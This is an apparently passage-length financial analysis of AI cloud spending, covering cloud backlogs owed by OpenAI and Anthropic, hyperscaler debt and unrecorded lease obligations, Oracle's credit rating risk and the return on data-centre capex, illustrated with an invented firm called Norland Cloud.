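Suppose an AI lab agrees to buy $100 billion of computing over ten years from Norland Cloud, the invented company from earlier sections. Norland reports $100 billion of RPO on the first day. A year later it has earned $10 billion of revenue and has $90 billion of RPO left. Some customers pay in advance, but *Cloud Commitment vs Deferred Revenue* (Sean, 2026) explains that a cloud commitment is mostly spending the seller has not yet billed.

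RPO can understate demand, because companies may leave out contracts of a year or less and much pay-as-you-go use. It can also be far smaller than the contract value in a press release, because it excludes anything the customer can cancel without a real penalty. For example, Anthropic is renting computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, for a total of up to $45 billion. But either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. If leaving costs nothing, only about $3.75 billion of that revenue is guaranteed at any time.

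If Norland's customer cancels, Norland removes the undelivered part of the contract from its RPO and collects any cancellation fee. If the two sides renegotiate, Norland adjusts the RPO to the new terms. If the customer can no longer pay, Norland has to stop counting revenue it doesn't expect to collect. None of this changes the revenue Norland has already earned, but it still owns a data centre it built for that customer.

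Say the data centre cost $50 billion and the lab fails after two years. Norland's RPO falls by $80 billion, but it has lost at most $30 billion, ignoring running costs, because the lab has already paid $20 billion. If Norland can rent the space to someone else at half the price, it earns $40 billion over the remaining eight years, which more than covers the loss, provided the chips last that long.

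The four companies' total grew from $2.1 trillion at the end of March to $2.34 trillion at the end of June, 186% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's share had reached $677 billion by the autumn, up 73%, according to Scott (2026), in *Microsoft's (NASDAQ*. Subtracting that from the June total suggests that Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle together held about $1.7 trillion, nearly four times as much as a year before.

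Much of this revenue is years away. OpenAI's commitments extend to 2030, and Anthropic's contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs for ten years.

### Wood's argument in October

龙 sets out the reasoning in Wood's quarterly report:

1. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle had $2.34 trillion of RPO at the end of June, $1.52 trillion more than a year earlier.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic owe about half of it, or roughly $1.17 trillion.
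3. Neither lab is profitable.
4. The cloud companies are investing in data centres now because they expect those payments later. In effect, they are making large unsecured loans to tenants that are still burning cash.
5. Lenders before the 2008 crisis also relied on future payments that they assumed would arrive.

Wood thinks the danger is greater for "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, because they borrow to buy the chips they rent out.

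The labs' figures support his estimate of about half. OpenAI told shareholders that it had committed about $665 billion to cloud providers by the end of 2025, according to 龙's *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, according to its filing for a share listing, as reported in Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. These commitments total about $1.05 trillion, or 45% of the June total. The match is rough, since the dates differ and some of the money will go to companies outside Wood's four. The suppliers' accounts don't help much, because they include Anthropic's largest contracts only within bigger totals, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

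If the labs owe $1.17 trillion, other customers owe about the same amount. The whole backlog was about $820 billion in June 2025, so the part owed by other customers must have grown by at least 43% in a year, which is strong by normal standards. But the labs could account for as much as three quarters of the $1.52 trillion increase, so the 186% growth rate is a poor measure of demand from ordinary businesses.

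The labs also supply a growing share of current revenue. Jefferies' technology analysts estimated that the labs accounted for 45% of Google Cloud's revenue and 25% of Microsoft Azure's in the second quarter. The analysts expected the labs' share of AWS revenue to rise from 6% to between 12% and 18% in the third quarter.

The Google estimate looks high. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter, so it was probably at least $15 billion in the second, and 45% of that is about $7 billion. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent about $12 billion on computing from all its suppliers in the whole first half. For the estimate to be right, OpenAI would have to be a large Google customer too.

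### How far the 2008 comparison holds

OpenAI most resembles American home buyers before 2008 in how it stays solvent. Many of those buyers could keep up their payments only by refinancing, which worked as long as house prices rose. OpenAI pays its bills partly by selling new shares, so its lenders depend on investors' confidence in its future as well as on its income.

Unlike a mortgage lender, which hands over all the money on the first day, a cloud company delivers computing month by month and can stop if the customer doesn't pay. It therefore cannot lose the full $1.17 trillion, but it can lose unpaid bills and whatever it spent on capacity that it can't use or rent to someone else. That potential loss, which RPO doesn't measure, is the relevant number and could still be hundreds of billions of dollars across the four companies.

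The labs pledge no assets, which is why Wood calls the credit unsecured. But if a lab stops paying, a cloud company that owns the data centre keeps the building, the power connection and the chips, and can use them for its own products or for another customer. A bank in 2008, by contrast, had to repossess a house and sell it in a falling market.

The cloud companies could also face a falling market. If both labs failed because businesses wanted less AI, the data centres would lose value just when their owners needed new tenants. Chips age much faster than houses, so waiting for a recovery would be expensive.

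The largest difference is leverage. In 2007 the big American investment banks had roughly $30 of assets for every $1 of their owners' money, and much of their borrowing was short-term. A small fall in the value of mortgages could wipe them out, and lenders could withdraw within days. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have paid for most of their building from operating cash flow, and most of their bonds run for years. They could write off a lot of capacity and still repay their debts. The comparison fits Oracle and CoreWeave better, because both owe a lot relative to their income and depend heavily on a few customers.

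With only two borrowers, the risk Wood describes is also more concentrated than that of American mortgages, which millions of households owed, and the failure of either borrower would matter enormously. But a cloud company can watch two customers closely and renegotiate with them, which banks found very hard to do with mortgages once investors had divided them up.

### Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay?

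Wood treats the labs as one kind of borrower, but their finances have moved apart. The table combines figures from 龙, from Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, and from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*:

| $ billion, 2026 | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
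| January–March | 5.7 | −9.3 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| April–June | About 6.7 | −10.1 | 11.6 | +1.0 |
| July–September | 10.0 | −10.9 | 17.0 | −0.6 |

OpenAI's third-quarter loss is an adjusted figure, so its losses may not be strictly comparable across the year. The two revenue columns aren't quite comparable either, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*).

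OpenAI fits Wood's description. It lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). Its revenue grew quickly in 2026, but it still lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far off from profitability".

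Its cash is also going faster than it planned. OpenAI had a little over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. It had expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. By December the estimate for 2026 was $45 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*. It used $3.7 billion of that in the first quarter, so without new funding it would end the year with about:

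$$73 - (45 - 3.7) \approx 32$$

That is $32 billion, well short of what OpenAI expected to need in 2027 even before the overrun. Ehsan adds that the company's latest funding round keeps shrinking and that it has put off its stock market listing until 2027. Meanwhile, the computing target OpenAI gave investors rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, although it also lowered its forecast of total cash burn to $278 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

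Anthropic is a much stronger borrower. It made an operating profit in the quarter that Wood's June figures cover. It had a small loss in the third quarter, but would have made about $1.4 billion without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. It also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash loss caused by investors' enthusiasm, which raised the value of notes that convert into its shares.

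Anthropic also has plenty of money for now. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In November it raised another $81.3 billion in the largest share listing ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Together, these sums would cover its $70.7 billion of computing and other commitments for the twelve months after September more than three times over, even if it earned nothing.

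The later years of Anthropic's commitments are harder to cover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion of the total falls before the end of 2030. After the first twelve months, that averages about $117 billion a year, while Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that its annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, which would be more than enough if that rate continued, but growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter.

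Anthropic has some room to cut back. About $213.8 billion of its commitments involve arrangements that it can end or that start only once certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Other contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the computers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company sizes its commitments for a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

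Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. Its RPO was about $10.8 billion in June, and many of its contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports. Payment on the cloud companies' long contracts with Anthropic therefore depends on Anthropic's short contracts with its customers. Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

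Taken together, the labs earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. The commitments that Wood attributes to them equal almost eleven years of such revenue:

$$\frac{1{,}170}{4 \times (10 + 17)} \approx 10.8$$

The payments would average $117 billion a year over ten years, or $234 billion a year over five. Even the lower figure is more than all of the labs' current annual revenue. The labs can pay for these contracts only if they keep growing fast, or if investors cover the shortfall until they have grown enough.

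Shares in two of OpenAI's suppliers fell on 8 October, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion. Investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. CoreWeave fell 8% and Oracle 6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, although the two revenue figures differed because people counted sales differently, not because OpenAI had lost business.

### Investments, sales and paper gains

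Some of the labs' money comes from the companies they pay. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. It paid $5 billion immediately and tied the rest to milestones. Anthropic in turn agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

Under this arrangement, Amazon earns revenue when Anthropic rents its computers, and it records a gain on its stake if other investors later buy Anthropic shares at a higher price. Both increase Amazon's reported profits, and a higher valuation makes it easier for Anthropic to raise money for more computing. If Anthropic's prospects worsened, the revenue and the gains would shrink at the same time.

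However, Amazon's new investment covers at most a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend, and the rest has to come from customers and other investors. The circular flow has helped start the spending, but it is too small to explain most of it.

Wood attributed the four hyperscalers' entire $222 billion rise in annual profits to the $224 billion rise in their non-operating income. But the profits appear to be after tax, while companies normally report non-operating income before tax. At the US federal rate of 21%, $224 billion of extra paper gains would add about $177 billion to profits, or around four fifths of the increase. The remaining $45 billion or so would come from the companies' normal business.

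The effect is clearest at Alphabet, whose profit rose to $112.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 from $28.2 billion a year earlier. The result included a $98 billion gain, mainly from its investments in other companies (Ortutay, 2026, *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*). Taxed at 21%, the gain added about $77 billion to profit. Without it, Alphabet would have earned roughly $35 billion, about a quarter more than the year before.

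Most of that gain came from SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, and not from OpenAI or Anthropic. This weakens Wood's account of a closed circle between cloud companies and labs, because a single quarter at Alphabet supplied more than 40% of the $224 billion. But SpaceX is partly connected to the circle because it rents computers to Anthropic.

Wood also notes that profits per share at S&P 500 companies grew by 18% a year over three years, while profits of non-financial companies in the US national accounts grew by 5%. He sees this as a sign of "financial engineering" and says the gap was last this wide at the peak of the dotcom bubble. National accounts exclude investment gains by definition, so the comparison partly repeats the point about those gains.

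Gains on shares don't help a company pay for a data centre unless it sells the shares. The gains matter to lenders mainly because they can hide how much the underlying business earns, and because they can reverse.

### Could other customers take the space?

The usual reply to Wood is that demand for cloud computing exceeds what the cloud companies can supply. Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, found that the three largest clouds were all short of capacity in the third quarter. Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, compares the hyperscalers to landlords who collect the rent "whoever the tenant is". On this view, if OpenAI gave up a data centre, another customer would soon take it.

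The best evidence of a computing shortage is the price buyers pay. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, even though it cost much more than computing under its multi-year contracts. A company wouldn't do that if cheaper capacity were available. But Anthropic is one of the two labs whose ability to pay is in doubt, so its demand doesn't show that other customers could replace it.

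How much the cloud companies would lose depends largely on why a lab ran into trouble. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, the winner would need more computing capacity and might take over OpenAI's. The cloud companies would lose some revenue during the switch and perhaps accept a lower price. If businesses decided that AI was worth less than they thought, or if cheaper models pushed down what any lab could charge, the cloud companies' other customers would be cutting back at the same time.

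Other customers could probably absorb the failure of one medium-sized contract within months, but not the loss of both labs. Their contracts grew by at least $350 billion in the year to June. At that pace, they would need more than three years to take up the $1.17 trillion of capacity that the labs have reserved, on top of their existing plans.

If the labs stopped paying, cloud companies would not have to finish every data centre they had planned. Amazon and Microsoft executives have stressed that they can slow their chip purchases if demand weakens, according to Global Macro Monitor's *The $2.5 T IOU*. But the cloud companies would still owe money under their own long contracts for buildings, memory chips and power.

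## How much debt can the companies carry once leases are counted?

Most of the cloud companies' own long contracts don't count as debt in their accounts. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each report debt of about one year's earnings or less, while Oracle reports more than four years' worth. Counting the data centres the companies have agreed to rent would raise debt to between 1.3 and 1.5 years of earnings for the four as a group, and to about nine years for Oracle.

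### Debt compared with earnings

Lenders usually judge a company's debt by its leverage, which is debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of an asset over its useful life. If Norland Cloud, the invented company from earlier sections, owes $100 billion and has EBITDA of $50 billion, its leverage is 2. If it also holds $40 billion in cash, its net leverage, which subtracts cash from debt before dividing, is 1.2.

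EBITDA makes companies that buy a lot of short-lived equipment look financially stronger than they are. Norland could spend $170 billion on servers that last five years without reducing its EBITDA, even though it will have to replace them. Leverage compares a company's debt with the size of its business, so it doesn't show how much cash is left to repay that debt.

| Company | S&P rating | Debt, mid-2026 ($ billion) | Debt ÷ EBITDA |
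|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | – | About 1 or less |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 98 | About 1 or less |
| Amazon | AA | – | About 1 or less |
| Meta | AA- or higher | About 84 | About 1 or less |
| Oracle | BBB- | 129.5 | 4.3 |

All the ratings except Meta's come from *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). Meta's comes from Ware and his co-authors, who gave it in November 2025. Oracle's debt and leverage come from Ranganathan's August Reuters article, *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. Meta's debt is the $29 billion it had in early October 2025 plus the $55 billion of bonds it had sold since.

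FactSet puts the net leverage of the four stronger companies well below the 1.0 to 1.5 range in which rating agencies typically consider a downgrade. Alphabet's net leverage was negative in June because it held $242.5 billion of cash and securities, more than twice its long-term debt.

### The case for more borrowing

According to Brill, the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly EBITDA has risen by $323 billion. Each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA came with $1.13 of extra debt. If both kept growing in that proportion, the ratio of debt to EBITDA would approach 1.13, however much the companies borrowed.

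How much debt the companies can carry depends on how fast their earnings grow. Brill cites projections that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would multiply it by 2.2. The companies could then double their debt and still have lower leverage than today. If EBITDA grew by only 15% a year, doubling the debt would raise leverage by about a third.

In a July report quoted by Axios, Moody's called credit measures "still very strong for most of these companies", although it saw a material shift in the structure of their balance sheets. It thought their investment-grade ratings faced no imminent risk, Ma reports.

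J.P. Morgan gave the largest estimate of how much more the hyperscalers could borrow, saying in August that they could sell another $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds. According to ANI's account of the report, this is how much they could sell before investors might worry about having too much money in a few borrowers. The bank noted that the bond market was far less concentrated than in earlier credit cycles.

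J.P. Morgan's number therefore measures how much more investors could lend, not how much the companies could repay. It would cover about four years of bond sales if the companies sold $420 billion a year, the amount Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2027. J.P. Morgan also earns money from arranging bond sales, so it has an interest in more of them.

A rough calculation shows what $1.7 trillion would do to leverage. The five companies had about $700 billion of debt in mid-2026, by FactSet's count. Their combined yearly earnings are about $790 billion, if the $760 billion of operating cash flow implied by Wood's May estimate for the four stands in for their EBITDA and Oracle adds $30 billion. In billions of dollars:

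$$\frac{700}{790} \approx 0.9 \qquad \frac{700 + 1{,}700}{790} \approx 3.0$$

Companies with leverage of 3 rarely have AA ratings. If earnings first grew for three years at the pace Brill cites, the same debt would put leverage at about 1.4. The bond market may be able to absorb another $1.7 trillion, but the companies probably couldn't borrow that much and keep their ratings unless earnings roughly doubled.

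### Did leverage double in six months?

The investment commentary *Watching Hyperscaler debt* claims that the hyperscalers' gross leverage doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 in the six months to July, and that it now exceeds the energy sector's. It gives no source or definition for these numbers.

Borrowing alone can't explain such a jump. If earnings had been flat, debt would have had to double, so about $350 billion of the $700 billion would have been new. The companies had sold only $194 billion of bonds by early July, and their earnings were rising. Such a jump is also impossible on Brill's measure, given his figures. If a company's leverage starts at 0.9 and it adds $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of earnings, its leverage can rise toward 1.13 but never pass it.

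A change in what counts as debt is a more likely explanation. FactSet reports about $820 billion of lease commitments that the five companies had not recorded as liabilities. Adding them to the $700 billion of debt and dividing by the same $790 billion gives leverage of 1.9, compared with 0.9 without them. The commentary may have compared a figure that excludes leases with one that includes them.

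Oracle can also distort an average. If the other four companies each had leverage of 1, a simple average of all five would be 1.7, because Oracle counts as much as Alphabet. But this would explain a high average better than a sudden rise, because Oracle's leverage was already above 4 in May 2025 by Moody's measure, according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion*.

### How obligations stay out of reported debt

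Suppose Norland signs a 15-year lease at $2 billion a year on a data centre its landlord has not built yet. Norland has promised to pay $30 billion, but under US accounting rules it records no liability until the landlord hands over the building. Until then, the promise appears only in the notes to its accounts, as a lease not yet commenced.

On handover, Norland records the present value of the rent, which is what the future payments are worth today after allowing for interest. At 5% a year, in billions of dollars, that is:

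$$2 \times \frac{1 - 1.05^{-15}}{0.05} \approx 20.8$$

Many leverage figures still leave this amount out, because companies list most property leases separately from their borrowing.

If Norland instead commits to buy $10 billion of memory chips next year, it records nothing until the supplier delivers them, even if the contract is take-or-pay, meaning Norland must pay for chips it doesn't take. Suppliers have become stricter about such terms. Global Macro Monitor reports that the memory maker Micron has signed customers to contracts of about five years, worth at least $100 billion in total, and that its rival Sandisk obtained $42 billion from three customers. Meta has set aside nearly $11 billion of its cash as security for equipment purchases, so it can't use that money for anything else.

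A hyperscaler can also rent from a separate company that borrows to build, the arrangement the BIS described. According to Real Investment Advice's *Hidden Debt* (2026), the hyperscaler often helps set up this company with a private investment firm, and the debt appears in the separate company's accounts.

### Meta's data centre in Louisiana

Meta used this method for the $27 billion Louisiana project that Bank of America included in its count of 2025 borrowing. The deal works as follows:

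1. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the separate company, and Meta owns the rest.
2. Meta doesn't control the company under accounting rules, so it leaves the company's debt out of its own accounts.
3. Meta rents the data centre for an initial four years and can extend the lease several times. It has to record only the years for which it is reasonably certain to stay.
4. Four years of rent would not repay the lenders, so Meta also gives a residual-value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the data centre is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit.

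Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the guarantee is for up to $28 billion, slightly more than the sum borrowed, and that Meta records no liability for it. Accounting rules require a tenant to record only what it will probably have to pay under such a guarantee. Meta can therefore record nothing as long as it expects to stay or expects the data centre to hold its value.

If the agreed amount were $25 billion when Meta left, and the data centre would sell for only $10 billion, Meta would owe the $15 billion difference. Such a shortfall is most likely after a collapse in demand for AI, when Meta would have a reason to leave and few other tenants would want the space.

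The short lease gives Meta valuable flexibility, since Shaping Tomorrow estimates that AI hardware lasts only four to six years. But the lenders are relying on Meta to keep paying rent or cover the loss in value, so for them the arrangement is close to a loan to Meta. Adding the full $28 billion to Meta's reported debt would raise it by a third.

### From $662 billion to more than $3 trillion

Estimates of these obligations differ mainly in which contracts they include. Moody's counted only data-centre leases. By its count, the five hyperscalers had committed to pay $969 billion in future rent at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet started. That $662 billion equalled 113% of their debt as adjusted by Moody's. Ma reports that the agency's total had reached $1.2 trillion by July 2026, including more than $820 billion for data centres still under construction.

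Nikkei also included contracts to buy equipment and counted $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt". The term is a little unfair, since much of the information came from notes the companies publish. Real Investment Advice added up figures from the companies' filings and got the same total: $420 billion for Meta, $408 billion for Alphabet, $339 billion for Microsoft, $273 billion for Oracle and $210 billion for Amazon.

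The total then rose above $2.5 trillion in second-quarter filings, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column summarised by Global Macro Monitor. More than half of the increase came from Alphabet, whose purchase commitments rose from $332 billion to $811 billion. Meta's leases and purchases rose to $628 billion, including $279 billion of data-centre leases, more than Oracle's $260 billion.

The Federal Reserve estimated in November that seven companies had more than $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt. The companies' reported debt was just over $800 billion in mid-2026, according to *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026).

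But the Fed warned that its total is not directly comparable with debt. The figure is the most the companies might ever have to pay, with no reduction for payments due many years from now. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recalculated the total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up about 4%, or roughly $120 billion. The chip maker Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion under one guarantee for a data centre in Ohio, but only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay.

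| Estimate ($ billion) | Made by | Companies | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 662 | Moody's, via Shaping Tomorrow | The five | Data-centre leases not yet commenced | End of 2025 |
| More than 820 | Moody's, via Ma | Hyperscalers | Leases on data centres under construction | July 2026 |
| 1,650 | Nikkei, via Ma | The five | Leases not yet commenced, purchases and separate companies | July 2026 |
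| More than 2,500 | Bloomberg Opinion, via Global Macro Monitor | Hyperscalers | Leases not yet commenced and purchases | 31 July 2026 |
| More than 3,000 | Federal Reserve, via Lichtenberg | Seven companies | Leases, contracts and guarantees | November 2026 |
| Just over 4,000 | Bank of England, via EconoTimes | Hyperscalers | Reported debt and obligations outside it | November 2026 |

The two central banks' figures roughly agree. Adding $800 billion of reported debt to the Fed's $3 trillion gives $3.8 trillion, which is close to the Bank of England's total.

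### Costs counted twice

Adding all of these obligations to debt would overstate what the companies owe. Suppose Norland plans $170 billion of capex next year and has already signed orders for $100 billion of it. An analyst who expects Norland to borrow for the full $170 billion, and then adds the orders to its debt, counts $100 billion twice. Adding Alphabet's $811 billion of purchase commitments to its debt creates the same problem, because much of that sum is for equipment that will later appear in its capex.

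Other commitments are future running costs. A ten-year electricity contract is like ten years of future wages, which nobody counts as debt. The cost of the electricity already reduces EBITDA in the year the company uses it.

Purchase commitments still matter because they make spending harder to cut. If demand weakens, a hyperscaler with no outstanding purchase orders can stop building and use its cash to repay lenders, but one with take-or-pay contracts has to keep buying. Lenders should therefore treat these commitments as a limit on how quickly a company can cut spending.

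Leases are much closer to debt. If Norland borrowed to build a data centre, the loan would count towards its leverage, and renting the same building for 15 years commits it to similar payments. But a fair calculation should count the present value of the rent as debt and measure EBITDA before rent, because the rent is now treated as repayment. It should also allow for what the new data centre will earn once it opens.

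Moody's already describes hyperscalers' leases as debt-equivalent and publishes its own total for them. S&P also took Oracle's future leases into account when it cut the company's rating, according to PPC Land (2026). Real Investment Advice therefore seems to overstate its case when it suggests that rating agencies still judge hyperscalers by their reported balance sheets, and that spreads could widen if this changed. Such a change would be less of a shock than the blog implies.

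### How much room the four companies have

Without Oracle, FactSet's totals leave about $570 billion of reported debt and $560 billion of unrecorded leases for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Set against $760 billion of yearly earnings, leverage is:

$$\frac{570}{760} \approx 0.75 \qquad \frac{570 + 560}{760} \approx 1.5$$

The second figure is too high because it counts in full the rent due many years from now. If the present value of the leases is 30% lower than the total rent, as it was for Norland, they are worth about $390 billion and leverage is about 1.3.

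The four companies could carry about $1.14 trillion of debt at leverage of 1.5, the top of FactSet's downgrade range. If leases aren't counted, they have room for $570 billion of new debt. Counting leases would cut that by about two thirds, to $180 billion, which is less than the companies raised from bonds in 2026.

They have more room than that in practice, because FactSet's range is for net leverage, which subtracts cash from debt. Alphabet alone had about $155 billion in cash, not counting its shares in other companies. Each 10% increase in earnings also lets the four companies carry another $114 billion of debt at the same leverage.

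If earnings fell by about 15%, the four companies' debt, including leases and before subtracting cash, would rise from 1.3 to 1.5 times earnings. With leases excluded, earnings would have to halve for the ratio to reach 1.5. The four can therefore afford the debt they have, but a few more years of borrowing and leasing at the current pace would put their ratings at risk if earnings stopped growing.

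The companies differ widely, which the averages don't show. Real Investment Advice compares debt with shareholders' equity, the value of a company's assets minus what it owes. Adding lease and purchase commitments to debt raises Meta's ratio from 0.36 to 2.08, and brings those of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to around 1. Including purchases inflates all four ratios, but Meta has clearly made the largest commitments for its size.

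### Oracle's position

Oracle has far less room to take on debt. In early November, S&P rated it BBB-, Moody's Baa2 and Fitch BBB, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026). S&P's rating was one step lower than the other two.

Its reported debt of $129.5 billion and leverage of 4.3 imply EBITDA of about $30 billion. It had also signed about $260 billion of data-centre leases, which run for 15 to 19 years. If Oracle pays that sum evenly over 17 years, the rent is about $15.3 billion a year. At an interest rate of 7%, the present value is about $149 billion, so leverage becomes:

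$$\frac{129.5 + 149}{30} \approx 9.3$$

This compares future rent with today's earnings. The leases start between Oracle's 2027 and 2029 financial years, and the data centres should bring in revenue from then on. Oracle would need EBITDA before rent of about $62 billion, roughly twice its current level, to bring leverage down to 4.5 with the leases included. Oracle is planning for growth on that scale, and S&P expects its cloud infrastructure business to rise from 27% of revenue to almost 60% by the 2028 financial year.

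S&P's leverage figure for May was lower, at 3.6. Ranganathan reports that S&P analyst Andrew Chang expected leverage to peak at 4.4 over the following two financial years. PPC Land writes that S&P added the $260 billion of leases to Oracle's debt, but S&P can't have added them all at once, because debt of about $400 billion would give leverage of 4.5 only if EBITDA were nearly $90 billion. S&P presumably adds each lease as it begins.

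S&P could cut the rating to junk if Oracle's leverage stays above 4.5. From the May figure of 3.6, EBITDA would have to fall by 20% to reach that level. From the expected peak of 4.4, a fall of just 2% would be enough:

$$1 - \frac{4.4}{4.5} \approx 2\%$$

One late data centre might reduce earnings by that much. S&P would not automatically lower Oracle's rating in response, because it looks at whether high leverage lasts. It could also lower the rating if it stops expecting Oracle to have positive free cash flow by the 2029 financial year, or if it takes a more negative view of the AI industry.

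The other agencies have been patient too. Fitch wrote in February that sustained leverage above 3.5, or above 4 with rent included, would lead to a negative rating action, yet it still rated Oracle BBB in November. Moody's confirmed its rating on 2 November but kept a negative outlook, which means a downgrade is possible. By Moody's measure, Oracle's leverage was above 4 and its free cash flow had been −$35 billion in the year to August. 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) adds that Moody's thinks Oracle's AI project could cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased sites.

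S&P acknowledged on a call with investors in July that Oracle's credit measures were not investment-grade at the time. It kept the rating because it expects the company's contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years. The accounting professor Koharki (2026) argues that S&P's forecasts are inconsistent in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. The forecasts show Oracle's debt rising 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs rising only 271%, which would require its average interest rate to fall by more than a quarter.

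That is hard to reconcile with the interest Oracle now pays. Its November notes carry rates of 7% to 8.65%, or about $777 million a year on $10 billion. Companies can add some interest to the cost of a building under construction, which might explain part of the gap in the forecasts. But Koharki has identified a real weakness, because higher interest costs would leave Oracle with less cash to reduce its debt.

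Oracle has tried to reassure lenders by promising to borrow less. On 28 October it limited new fundraising from the capital markets to $20 billion through its 2030 financial year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). Five days later it used up the whole amount by selling notes and shares. The limit doesn't cover refinancing, and Oracle also expects suppliers to give it credit and customers to pay in advance or provide their own hardware, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes for Nov. 4* (2026).

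If those sources fall short, Oracle will have to break its promise or slow construction. Oracle relies heavily on OpenAI, which accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have agreed to pay it. Oracle's customer contracts last up to five years, while its leases last at least 15, so it will have to find new customers or renew old contracts several times to cover the rent. Chang called this mismatch an "absolutely key risk".

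A downgrade would worsen Oracle's position, because the interest on a $10 billion credit line and the funding of a $14 billion data-centre project in Michigan are linked to its rating. If S&P alone cut Oracle to junk, its bonds would probably stay in Bloomberg's investment-grade index, which uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. A second agency would also have to cut Oracle to junk, which for Moody's or Fitch would mean lowering the rating by two steps. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, said in the summer that a fall to junk was a medium-term risk and not an immediate one.

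## Will the AI spending earn an adequate return?

The four stronger companies can carry their debt as long as their earnings keep growing, and that growth depends on how much the new data centres bring in. In July Wood cited a forecast that the four would spend $870 billion on capex in 2027. To earn a 10% return on that, they would need roughly $315 billion of revenue a year, or about $400 billion if servers last three years instead of six. Cloud revenue is growing fast enough to make the lower figure plausible, but most of the profits so far come from data centres the companies built before the heaviest spending began.

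### How to measure the return

Return on invested capital (ROIC) is a business's yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money invested in it. If Norland Cloud, the fictional company from earlier sections, puts $100 billion into data centres that earn $12 billion a year after tax, its ROIC is 12%.

*What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* (Shipp and Beale, 2026), a study for the US broker LPL, compares return on invested capital with the cost of capital, which is the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. An investment that earns less than this destroys value for shareholders even if it makes a profit. Shareholders take more risk than lenders and require a higher return, so the cost of capital is well above the about 5% that a safe company pays on its bonds.

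Operating profit is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, which is the share of an asset's cost charged each year. A shorter useful life makes that share larger. The company estimates the useful life itself, and depreciation starts only when the asset is ready for use.

### What $870 billion has to earn

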